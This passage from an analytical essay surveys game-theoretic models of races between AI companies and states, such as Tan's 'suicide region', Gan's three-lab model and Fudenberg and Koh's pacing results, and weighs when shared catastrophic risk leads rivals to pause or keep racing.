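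A team gets 1 for a safe win, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, and one of them reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth the safety level, s, multiplied by e, so the team gains εse/μ. But its AI is now more dangerous if it wins, which happens one time in n, so it also loses ε/n. Reducing safety stops being worthwhile when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If that formula gives more than 1, the team stays at full safety.

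When μ is 1, two teams with full enmity choose a safety level of 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. With five such teams, 80% do. If enmity is only 0.5, two teams choose full safety, but five teams still face a 60% risk of disaster.

Knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous. If every team's capability is public, the leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows. For two teams with full enmity and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average lead is one third. The average safety level is therefore also one third, and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

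The prize in this model is always worth 1, so the model can't represent a reward that grows over time. Its teams take less care when coming second gets worse. Premise 1 would follow if a company that falls behind a rival today loses some customers, but would lose everything once a rival's systems could improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues assume a level of enmity without explaining where it comes from, and their teams choose only once, with no chance to stop halfway.

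### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argued that the threat of a catastrophe, however terrible, would not frighten the racers into waiting. David Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University, first released the paper in December 2025.

He imagines two players who can each launch an AI worth V, at a cost of I. The AI is safe with probability π (pi). If it isn't, both players lose D. In the simplest case the winner takes the whole prize, so the two players can expect the following:

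- the leader gets πV − (1 − π)D − I
- the follower gets −(1 − π)D

The loss from catastrophe, D, is the same whether a player leads or follows. Leading is therefore better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

For example, suppose the prize is 60, the cost of launching is 10, the chance of safety is 50% and the loss from catastrophe is 100 each. The leader can expect 30 − 50 − 10, or −30, and the follower can expect −50. Both would be better off if nobody launched, but each would rather lead than follow. If the loss is 200 instead, the leader can expect −80 and the follower −100, so leading is still better by 20.

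Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the suicide region. In the example it runs from 20, where leading becomes better than following, to 120, where launching would be worthwhile even without a rival. Doubling the loss from catastrophe moves the upper end to 220 but leaves the players just as eager to launch, so launching is a mistake over a wider range of prizes.

The result depends on what a player expects to happen if it waits. Tan compares launching with waiting while a rival launches just as unsafely. If waiting meant that nobody launched, the loss from catastrophe would count in full against launching. He has therefore shown only that danger doesn't deter a player who believes the race can't be stopped. He cites a contrary result from three researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation. In their model, players decide whether to cooperate before the race begins,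 and mutual restraint becomes stable once the loss from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that the AI race is already under way.

He also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race unless it led to rules that changed what the players stand to gain or lose. The Hugging Face incident, a mild test of this prediction, led to requests for a slower pace but no industry-wide pause.

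Another part of Tan's model supports premise 1 more directly. A player who thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, because doing so prevents the rival's more dangerous launch. Tan calls this the saviour premium, and it equals the loss from catastrophe multiplied by the difference in safety. With a difference of ten percentage points, it is worth 10 when the loss is 100 and 20 when the loss is 200. Here the reward for hurrying grows with the danger, and it grows most for the people who worry most. Two companies can also each believe they are the safer one. Tan cites Amodei, Altman and Musk as leaders who have justified building AI on similar grounds.

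He proposes changing the payoffs. In the example with a loss of 100, guaranteeing the runner-up about 45% of the prize would stop either player from launching before it benefited the two of them combined. The same would be true if the leader had to deposit twice the loss from catastrophe and forfeited the deposit if it launched without a safety certificate. He accepts that nobody could afford such a deposit against a global catastrophe, but thinks smaller deposits would still help.

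### Gan's three labs

Gan's model adds a timeline, so he can estimate how much competition speeds companies up. Three labs progress from AI that automates engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. Each lab puts 5% of its computing power into safety research and chooses how to split the rest between capability research and serving customers. The split stays fixed throughout, while the lab's computing power doubles every six months.

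As in Binder's model, hazard comes from both using AI systems and training stronger ones, and here both kinds increase with capability. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36% of what it would otherwise have been. Three quarters of the hazard lies in the second half of the climb in capability, which takes only about three months at full speed. A lab that goes more slowly knows more about safety when it reaches that half, but it also spends longer exposed to the hazard at each level.

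Gan then asks how much safety a month's delay has to buy before a lab will accept it. Hazard adds up over time, so he measures the benefit as a cut in the total. At the racing pace, one more month removes 8.3 percentage points of cumulative hazard. (This is not quite the same as the chance of catastrophe. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 12% over a year, but the chance of catastrophe in that year is about 11%.)

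If a common rule set the same research share for every lab, the labs would accept any month of delay that cut risk by at least 0.25 percentage points. This threshold comes from ordinary impatience, at a discount rate of 3% a year. Two things raise it when labs choose separately.

The first is the hazard to other labs, which each lab ignores. One lab's speed creates a third of the industry's hazard, and a catastrophe would ruin all three labs, but the lab counts only its own loss. It therefore wants three times as much safety, or 0.75 points, in return for giving up a month.

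The contest for leadership adds much more, because half of the labs' combined value at the end is a prize that only one of them wins. Each month of head start raises a lab's odds against a rival by about 7.5%, so a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of the prize instead of one in three. With two rivals to beat and half the value at stake, the contest adds 2 × 0.5 × 7.5, or 7.5 points. That brings the total to about 8.3 points, 33 times what labs would ask for under a common rule, where they all move together and going faster wins nobody the prize.

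| Arrangement | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the climb | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate choices, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Using only 0.06% of a lab's computing power for research is almost a pause at first. But the lab's computing power grows nearly 3,000-fold in 69 months, so by the end 0.06% of it would be more than the lab had in total at the beginning.

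The common rule in this model is the one that makes the labs richest. Gan leaves out what customers would gain and how a catastrophe would harm anyone else. On his numbers, three labs that cared only about money would want to take more than four extra years if each could be sure the others would do the same.

### How much the contest explains

Removing the contest cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction a common rule achieves. The contest's share is smaller if it is removed second. Making each lab count all the hazard it creates, while leaving the contest in place, would cut the chance to 33%, and removing the contest after that accounts for only 39% of the reduction. The contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects, because a lab that counts a third of the hazard behaves as though every gain from speed, including a better chance at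 the prize, were three times as large.

Gan repeated the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed.

| Share of the gap between racing and a common rule | 75% chance of catastrophe | 25% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Contest, average of the two | 65% | 44% |
| Ignored hazard, average of the two | 35% | 56% |

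On average, rivalry is the larger part of the problem at 75%, and the ignored hazard is the larger part at 25%. Gan assumed that labs spend half their computing power on capability research in both cases, then adjusted the strength of the contest until they did. More danger gives labs more reason to slow down, so he needed a stronger contest to keep them at the same speed. The comparison therefore doesn't show that rivalry gets stronger as danger rises.

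### More labs, one careful lab and open publication

Adding competitors makes the race faster. With two labs, each spends 11% of its computing power on capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four or five, each spends the maximum of 95% and the chance is 81%. These figures assume that an extra lab adds nothing to the industry's total hazard at a given pace. If every lab adds its own hazard, each may slow a little as others join, but the total risk still rises in all the cases Gan tried, from one lab to five.

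One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk a little. If it cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the improvement from applying the same limit to everyone. People often warn that rivals would speed up instead, and Gan finds that this can also happen. If the prize were smaller compared with the value that labs keep whoever wins, rivals would respond to a slight slowdown by going faster. Three labs that only promised to follow the common pace would not keep to it, because each would gain by speeding up again.

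If every lab had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the labs would use all the rest for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. Gan therefore expects the race to continue as fast as before under the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies accepted safety audits but no limit on speed.

Open publication works much better in the model. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead and the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also move all the labs forward together, so its share of the gain from speed would shrink to match the share of the hazard it takes into account. The labs would then slow to the pace a common rule would set, without anyone ordering them to.

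This doesn't contradict the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information makes races more dangerous, because they studied teams that know how far ahead or behind they are, not teams that share their research. Gan acknowledges that publication would work less well in practice than in his model. A lab that published late would keep a head start, labs could hold some work back, and foreign rivals could read everything published. His model also leaves out criminals who might use what the labs publish.

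### Where the numbers come from and where they fail

None of the main inputs was measured. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. He assumed the research share of 50% and the size of the prize himself. He set the strength of the contest to whatever value makes labs choose 50%, so the model attributes to the contest everything that impatience and ignored hazard don't explain. Gan says this choice largely determines how much of a lab's impatience with delay the model attributes to the contest. The comparison between 18 and 69 months is best read as an illustration of how far apart the two paces could be.

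The model can't reproduce the assumed speed if the climb would take less than about 13 months. A lab whose rivals spent 50% would then do better either by almost stopping or by going as fast as possible. The climb could be that short, since the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for it run from 9 to 18 months. If Gan keeps the contest at its original strength instead of adjusting it, labs facing a climb of 9 or 12 months still race, but they go as fast as they can instead of spending 50%.

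The model also fails when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. At 10%, a month's delay removes only 0.63 points of hazard, less than the 0.75 needed to justify the delay given labs' impatience and the hazard they ignore. Labs would then go faster than the assumed pace even without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, but argues that the chance at full speed should be higher than such general estimates. For anyone who disagrees, his model implies that labs race mainly because the danger, as they count it, is too small to slow them down.

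The argument also assumes that delay makes AI safer. If safety research produced no new knowledge, neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down, because waiting would only add months of exposure.

The most important limit for premise 1 is that each lab in Gan's model picks one research share and keeps it throughout, so no lab can see the danger rising in the last few months and decide again. The model also leaves out the revenue that labs earn along the way and the money they owe. Gan's results support the claim that rivalry and disregard for harm can keep labs going at a terrible risk, but they can't show that the incentive to continue grows with the risk.

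### A bigger prize is also more to lose

A catastrophe would wipe out a company's value, so a more valuable company has more reason to avoid one. Suppose that launching a system would increase a company's value by a fraction g if all goes well, and reduce it to nothing if there is a catastrophe, which has probability p. The launch is worthwhile on average if (1 − p)(1 + g) is greater than 1, or equivalently if p is less than g/(1 + g). A launch that adds 10% to the company's value is therefore worth a risk of up to 9%, and one that doubles it is worth a risk of up to 50%. This limit doesn't depend on the company's size, so Anthropic should be no keener to gamble at $1.75 trillion than it was at $965 billion if the next model would add the same percentage.

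Gan's model has the same property. If all the labs' stakes doubled, they would choose the same pace. Their behaviour depends on how much of the value goes to the winner. If he reduces the prize from half of the total to a quarter and changes nothing else, racing labs cut their research share from 50% to about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. If he raises it to three quarters, they go as fast as they can, and the chance rises to 81%.

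Record share prices are therefore poor evidence for premise 1. Better evidence would be that each new model brings in a larger percentage gain than the last and takes customers that a rival can't win back, as would happen if a lead compounded. If rivals keep catching up within a few months, as they could if leads are easy to copy, the companies' growing wealth should make them somewhat more cautious.

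The objection is weaker in Tan's model, where the loss from catastrophe is fixed regardless of the prize, so a bigger prize does make launching more attractive. This assumption may fit a government, which would lose its country in a catastrophe whether or not AI had made it rich. It fits a company less well, since most of what a company can lose is its own value.

Danger can also make an agreement more attractive. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the race model of Armstrong and colleagues by letting firms promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. In the race between two teams with full enmity and public capabilities, each has a one-in-two chance of winning and the AI is safe only a third of the time, so each can expect a sixth of the prize. If both pledged to donate the whole prize, neither would have reason to skimp on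 safety. Each would be better off as long as it thought the donated prize was worth more than a sixth as much as winning. With five teams, the race is more dangerous and each can expect only a thirtieth of the prize, which makes the pledge even more attractive.

Bova and colleagues conclude that firms gain most from such a promise when the competition is most dangerous, which is nearly the opposite of premise 1. Their clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed, and each firm has to believe that the winner would pay. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, whose 2026 model Gan cites, reach a related result without any pledge. In their model, two firms cannot keep racing forever if the risk they share is high enough.

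## When shared danger gives rival firms a reason to stop

The main objection to premise 1 is that a catastrophe would end every AI company's profits, so rising danger gives even a firm that cares only about money a reason to stop. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how much danger racing adds and what the firm expects its rivals to do.

### Two firms and two choices

Suppose two equally capable firms are competing to build a system that will earn the winner 100 and the loser nothing. Each decides whether to race or to pause for safety research, without knowing the other's choice. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance is 75%. Either firm could cause a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if both pause and higher if either races.

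Say that racing raises the chance of catastrophe to 10%. The table gives each firm's expected earnings, with firm A's first.

| 10% risk if anyone races | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 47.5, 47.5 | 22.5, 67.5 |
| A races | 67.5, 22.5 | 45, 45 |

A lone racer expects 67.5 because it has a 75% chance of winning and a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe. A expects more from racing than from pausing, whether B pauses (67.5 against 47.5) or races (45 against 22.5). B faces the same choice, so both race and each expects 45, although each would expect 47.5 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because each firm would race even if it were certain the other would pause.

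Now let racing raise the chance of catastrophe to 50%.

| 50% risk if anyone races | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 47.5, 47.5 | 12.5, 37.5 |
| A races | 37.5, 12.5 | 25, 25 |

If B pauses, A now does better by pausing too, because a lone racer's expected earnings fall below 47.5 once the risk passes about 37%. But Tan is right about a firm whose rival is racing. If B races, A should race too at any risk short of 100%, because B has already made the catastrophe as likely as it is going to be. Pausing would lower A's odds of winning without making anyone safer.

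The second game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither firm can gain by changing only its own choice. Both firms pause in one and race in the other. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

A larger prize would not change the 37% switching point, but a more decisive lead would raise it. If racing alone gave a firm a 90% chance of winning instead of 75%, it would keep racing against a paused rival until the risk reached about 47%. A compounding lead could therefore offset growing danger, but even a firm certain to win by racing alone would do better to pause alongside its rival once the risk passed 52.5%.

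### How much trust a pause needs

In the stag hunt, a firm has to guess what its rival will do. At a risk of 50%, A gains 10 by pausing if B pauses and loses 12.5 by pausing if B races. Pausing is therefore the better bet if A thinks B is at least 56% likely to pause. The same sum at other levels of risk gives:

| Risk of catastrophe if anyone races | How likely A must think it is that B will pause |
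|---|---|
| 40% | 86% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 70% | 23% |
| 90% | 6% |

In this case, a pause gets easier to hold as danger grows, contrary to premise 1. When the danger is near 40%, a little doubt about the rival is enough to break the pause, but at 90% it can hold despite a great deal of doubt.

The heads of the leading companies describe a problem of trust. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These answers fit a stag hunt, but they don't rule out a prisoner's dilemma, because a firm in the first table would also prefer a shared pause to a shared race, though it would gain most if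 only its rival paused.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) reach a similar view of countries, arguing that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma and that cooperation is achievable. A philosophy teacher makes the case with simpler arithmetic in an online post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026). In this model, nothing happens if nobody builds superintelligence, but anyone who builds it either wins or loses control and dooms everyone. A 10% chance of doom is enough to turn the race into a stag hunt if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% chance is enough if doom is 99 times as bad.

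The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", because whoever loses the race is finished. Making defeat worse does not move the switching point, which depends only on how winning compares with doom, but it does mean a player must be more confident that its rival will stop. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and has a 20% chance of happening. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a player needs to be about 44% sure that its rival will stop. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be 71% sure. Ash's fear is therefore a reason a pause might fail, but it doesn't make the race a prisoner's dilemma.

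A commenter suggested that, for a leader who would otherwise age and die, winning might mean living more or less forever. Anyone who values winning that highly would have to see a much greater chance of doom before preferring a shared pause to racing alone.

### A finish line that could be close

RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), whose result Tan disputes, used almost the same structure for two countries in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Each country can develop AI at a baseline pace or accelerate, and if either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. If the prize is 100 for coming first and nothing for coming second, and a country that accelerates alone has the same 75% chance of winning, accelerating alone raises its expected prize by 25. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if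 the shared loss is below 25, but staying at the baseline pace together is stable if it is above 25. As in Tan's model, the loss is fixed, so a bigger prize does make racing more tempting.

They then let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, collecting ordinary returns on AI in the meantime. Each country can stay careful as long as the other does, and accelerate for good once the other breaks the deal. Suppose each country gets 3 per round if both are careful and 1 if both accelerate, while a country accelerating alone gets 4. Suppose also that the shared cost is 10, well below 25. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each round, both countries do much better by keeping the deal than by breaking it, because they can expect many more good rounds. By Abraham and colleagues' formula, the deal collapses once that chance exceeds about 44%.

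This supports premise 1. When AGI is close, a firm that breaks the deal wins or loses the race before any punishment can do it much harm. But if the shared cost is above 25, the effect disappears and the deal holds however near AGI is. Abraham and colleagues also compared races with different fixed odds of ending each round, rather than following a single race as its end drew nearer.

### Firms that can slow down at any time

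Fudenberg, an economist at MIT, and Koh, at Columbia University, built a model closer to the situation premise 1 describes. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, published in September, two firms can change speed whenever they like, unlike the labs in Gan's model, which choose once. It works as follows:

- Each firm's capability grows at a speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which is racing.
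- A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed, g, somewhere between 0 and 1, as safety research advances.
- While the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Above it, the hazard rises, or at least never falls, as the distance grows.
- A firm's profits grow at a rate α (alpha) with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β (beta) with its rival's.
- A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

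Firms that start level on the threshold can stay there by moving at speed g. Fudenberg and Koh call this pacing, and it carries no risk. Racing takes the firms further and further above the threshold, and the hazard changes as they go. Fudenberg and Koh therefore summarise it as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would give racing the same value.

Racing adds 1 − g more capability than pacing in each unit of time. Each unit of capability raises a firm's own profits by α and lowers its rival's by β, so profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) when both firms race than when both pace. Pacing together beats racing together when the effective hazard is higher than that. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its losses to the rival's progress do not shrink. The hazard has to exceed that amount before racing stops being the best reply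 to a rival that always races.

In one of their numerical cases, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the two cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard | What firms starting level on the threshold can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not a race in which neither ever slows |

The effective hazard in this case is 0.9, which would mean a 59% chance of disaster in each unit of time. For every unit of current profit, pacing is worth 0.40 and racing about 0.345. Both firms would rather they both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm with a small lead paces until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing. The firm that paced ends up with 0.340, slightly less than if it had never slowed.

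Above the upper cutoff, trust matters much less. The hazard depends only on the more advanced firm's capability, so when the leader slows down, everyone is safer until the follower catches up. If the hazard is high enough, that temporary safety is worth more to the leader than the lead it loses. In the two-firm example, a firm that pauses alone gets no such benefit, because the danger is just as great with one firm racing as with two.

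Faster safety research also helps. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, raising g from one half to three quarters halves both cutoffs, and a hazard of 0.9 is then enough to rule out permanent racing. But if the hazard grows steadily with distance, some levels of danger still allow a race even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

### A little past the threshold and far past it

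The result closest to premise 1 concerns firms that are level with each other and already above the threshold. If they pause, the danger continues until safety research catches up, which takes longer the further past the threshold they are. Under the pacing strategy, the firms pause if they are slightly past the threshold but race if they are far past it.

A pause costs a firm growth now in return for safe profits later. Close to the threshold, the wait is short and the firm will probably survive it. Far above, the wait is long and a disaster will probably come first, so the firm does better to take what profits it can. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give these values for the numerical case above:

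| Distance past the threshold | Chance of disaster before safety catches up | Value of pausing | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 0.350 | 0.291 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.181 | 0.175 |
| 0.7 | 96% | 0.143 | 0.144 |

In this example, the firms give up on pausing very late, at a distance of about 0.65, when a pause would end in disaster more than nine times out of ten. They then race, even though racing makes disaster certain in the end. They are also extremely impatient, valuing profits one unit of time ahead at about 5% of the same profits today.

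A pause would therefore be easiest to hold just after firms cross the threshold, when a short wait restores safety, and would fail only if they had gone far past it. This differs from the pattern in premise 1, and it makes knowing where the threshold is more valuable, because two firms that believed they were still below it could race well past the point where a short pause would have been enough.

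A leader may also be tempted to delay its pause. If it starts slightly above the threshold with a rival behind it, it may do best to race a little further first, keeping more of its lead while the rival catches up.

*Racing to Ruin*, the July paper, describes a related effect. In its main model, only developing new technology creates danger, so stopping removes the danger and a higher hazard always shortens the race. Fudenberg and Koh then consider danger that stays at its current level after everyone stops. In that case, a firm's restraint depends on how much danger the next step would add, compared with the danger it already faces.

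For example, suppose the next step would raise profits by 20% and the yearly hazard by 10 percentage points, and the firm discounts the future at 10% a year. If the hazard is already 10%, a steady income of 1 a year is worth 5 today. The step would cut that to 4, so the firm stops. If the hazard is already 90%, the same income is worth only 1, and the step would raise it to about 1.09, so the firm continues. Fudenberg and Koh call this having "nothing left to lose". It is the strongest case in their work for the claim that danger makes stopping harder, but it applies only if the danger is severe and a pause can't reduce it.

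### Progress that rivals cannot see

A firm could speed up work on unreleased models without its rivals noticing. In the September paper, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm sees its rival's capability only after a fixed delay. A firm that starts racing in secret gains 1 − g of extra capability for each unit of delay. Once the rival finds out, it can race too, but no faster than the first firm, so it never catches up.

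The longest delay that still allows pacing depends on the danger. With the same α, β, g and discount rate as before, and a constant hazard above the threshold, the formula gives:

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest delay at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

Secrecy does the most harm when pacing is only slightly better than racing. As the danger grows, the lead a firm gains by cheating becomes less valuable, because the race that follows will probably destroy both firms. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by giving an outside "embedded evaluator" continuing, employee-like access to their work. Openness makes a pause possible but doesn't guarantee one, since racing remains an equilibrium whatever the length of the delay.

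The July paper considers a different fear, that the rival may be a type of firm that never stops, rather than a sensible one that might. Stopping is permanent, and news of it takes time to arrive. In the worked example, taking the unit of time as a year, firms discount the future at 10% a year and a race brings disaster after one year on average. Suppose that news of a stop takes two years on average. A sensible firm will never stop if it thinks its rival is less than about 9% likely to be sensible too, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Between 9% and 17%, sensible firms may all stop at once or may all race. Above 17%, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and at 50% two sensible firms race forever at most about 4% of the time.

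Those thresholds are low because the example is so dangerous. But faster news doesn't always help. With faster news, a firm loses less by carrying on until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for confirmation, neither stops. For a firm that puts the chance of a sensible rival at about 8%, a shared stop is possible if news takes more than about 28 months, impossible if it takes between 7 and 28 months, and possible again below 7 months, when it becomes worthwhile to be the first to stop.

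### When two states would gain from a moratorium

Governments could want a moratorium for equally selfish reasons. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, published in May, modelled two states that each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its system. If the winner had paused, there is none. They based the 15% loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Four other quantities decide the outcome:

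- the capability gap between the leading state and the other
- the winner's advantage, from 0, where a safe loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where it gets nothing
- the cost of losing control, measured against the benefit of a safe win
- technological uncertainty, which makes a lead or a burst of speed less likely to decide who wins

For two evenly matched states, the formulas give the following thresholds. A cost of 2 means losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

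| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Cost at which a shared pause becomes stable | Cost at which each pauses whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the lower threshold, both states race. Between the two thresholds, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same. Above the higher threshold, both pause even without trust. Greater uncertainty favors pausing because it reduces the advantage of racing alone. A state that races alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82% when uncertainty is 0.1, but only to 68% when it is 0.2.

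A clear lead can lower the cost at which both states pause without having to trust each other. Suppose one state would have an 88% chance of winning if both made the same choice, with the winner's advantage set at 1 and uncertainty at 0.1. The leader pauses, whatever the other state does, once the cost reaches about 1.4. The state behind keeps racing until the cost reaches about 3.6, because a paused leader gives it a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call the range in between "Subversion". Above 3.6, both states pause. Evenly matched states don't reach this point until the cost is 8.9.

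Pausing can be a state's best choice here even if its rival races, because the risk depends only on how cautious the winner is. A state that pauses and still wins has prevented a catastrophe. Under the same assumption in the two-firm example, once racing carried a risk above 52.5%, each firm would do best to pause whatever its rival did. How much trust a pause needs therefore depends partly on the technical question of whether the loser's careless system can still cause a catastrophe.

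Roussel and colleagues think that states increasingly see losing control as harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite the 2023 open letter, a poll from that year in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit that November, and the government safety institutes that followed. This evidence is weak. A single poll can't show a trend, and people who worry more may think a catastrophe is more likely rather than worse, which would change the 15% but not how harmful they think it would be. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

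A model in which states choose only once also cannot show whether a moratorium would last. Roussel and colleagues expect that, if states could choose repeatedly, pausing would make sense only until the next gain in safety was worth less than the advantage of getting ahead of the rival.

### More firms, different beliefs and harm to outsiders

All these models have two players, but at least four or five companies are near the frontier. In the two-firm example, a lone racer is three times as likely to win as a firm that pauses. If that ratio stays the same, the risk at which a firm does better to pause when all the others pause rises from 37% with two firms to 47% with three and 56% with five. A firm with more rivals also has less reason to trust that all of them will pause. If it thinks each of four rivals is 90% likely to pause, independently of the others, it should put the chance that all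 four pause at only about 66%. Fudenberg and Koh's July argument for stopping extends to any number of firms, but only if every firm immediately sees when another stops and knows that the rest are rational.

The players in these models also agree about how dangerous the race is. If one firm put the risk at 10% and its rival put it at 50%, the first firm would race whatever the rival did, and the rival, knowing this, would race too.

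The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model may be more selfish than real ones, because a disaster costs them only their future profits. As the two note, pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society. In the two-firm example, if each firm counted a catastrophe as a loss of 100, as large as the prize, a shared pause would become stable at a risk of about 19% instead of 37%. If each counted it as a loss of 900, the figure would be about 7%, and even the first table, with its 10% risk, would become a stag hunt. A law that made firms expect to pay for the harm would have the same effect. Neither concern for society nor liability would give a firm a reason to pause if its rival was certain to race, because in that example pausing alone would not make a catastrophe less likely.

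## Whether the least cautious developer sets the pace

Rising danger gives a company a reason to stop only if the company sees the danger and cares about the harm. Premise 2 is that at least one company will either miss the danger or not care about the harm, and will continue and set the pace after the others have stopped. What could restrain that company depends on why it continues.

### Three kinds of recklessness

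People call a company reckless when it accepts more risk than others would, believes the risk is smaller, or cares less about harm to outsiders. The three are easy to confuse because they lead to the same decision.

Suppose a training step carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. Success would be worth 10 to the company that takes the step. In a catastrophe, that company would lose 40 and everyone else would lose 150. A careful company counts the whole loss of 190. It therefore accepts a risk of at most 10 ÷ (10 + 190), or 5%, and stops. The other three companies in the table go ahead.

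| Company | Gain from success | Loss it counts | Highest risk it accepts | Its estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 190 | 5% | 10% |
| Eager | 30 | 190 | 14% | 10% |
| Optimistic | 10 | 190 | 5% | 2% |
| Indifferent | 10 | 40 | 20% | 10% |

A law that made companies pay for all the harm they cause would stop the indifferent company, which would then count 190 in harm and accept only a 5% risk. But a court can't collect more than a company is worth, and after an extinction it can't collect anything. Tan adds that players may differ in how exposed they are to a misaligned AI, so a company might also ignore a danger because most of the harm would fall on others.

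The same law would not affect the optimistic company, which already counts the whole loss but doesn't expect it to happen. A penalty would have to raise the total above 490 to change its mind. Evidence is a much easier remedy, because the company will stop once its estimate of the risk passes 5%. Reassurance about rivals won't help, since a company that thinks the risk is low enough sees nothing to gain from a shared pause, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

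Evidence would not change the eager company's decision, because it already believes the 10% figure. The company would stop if sharing its winnings, as in the pledges that Bova and colleagues studied, cut its gain below about 21. A moratorium would cover all three companies, but governments would have to enforce it hardest against whichever one still wanted to continue.

### Five labs that all mean well

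A pause can fail even if no company is eager or indifferent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagined a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any member can take a step that affects the whole group, and each judges independently whether it is a good idea.

Suppose the step is unsafe, and each of five labs has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. Each lab has an 80% chance of holding back, so the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 67%. In general, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is each lab's chance of error and N is the number of labs. At the same 20% error rate, it is 36% with two labs and 89% with ten.

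The labs in this example are as likely to be too gloomy as too hopeful. But the most hopeful lab decides, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

One of their possible historical cases resembles the AI race. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission might produce an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he disclosed the idea because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, and his disclosure set off Britain's own project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

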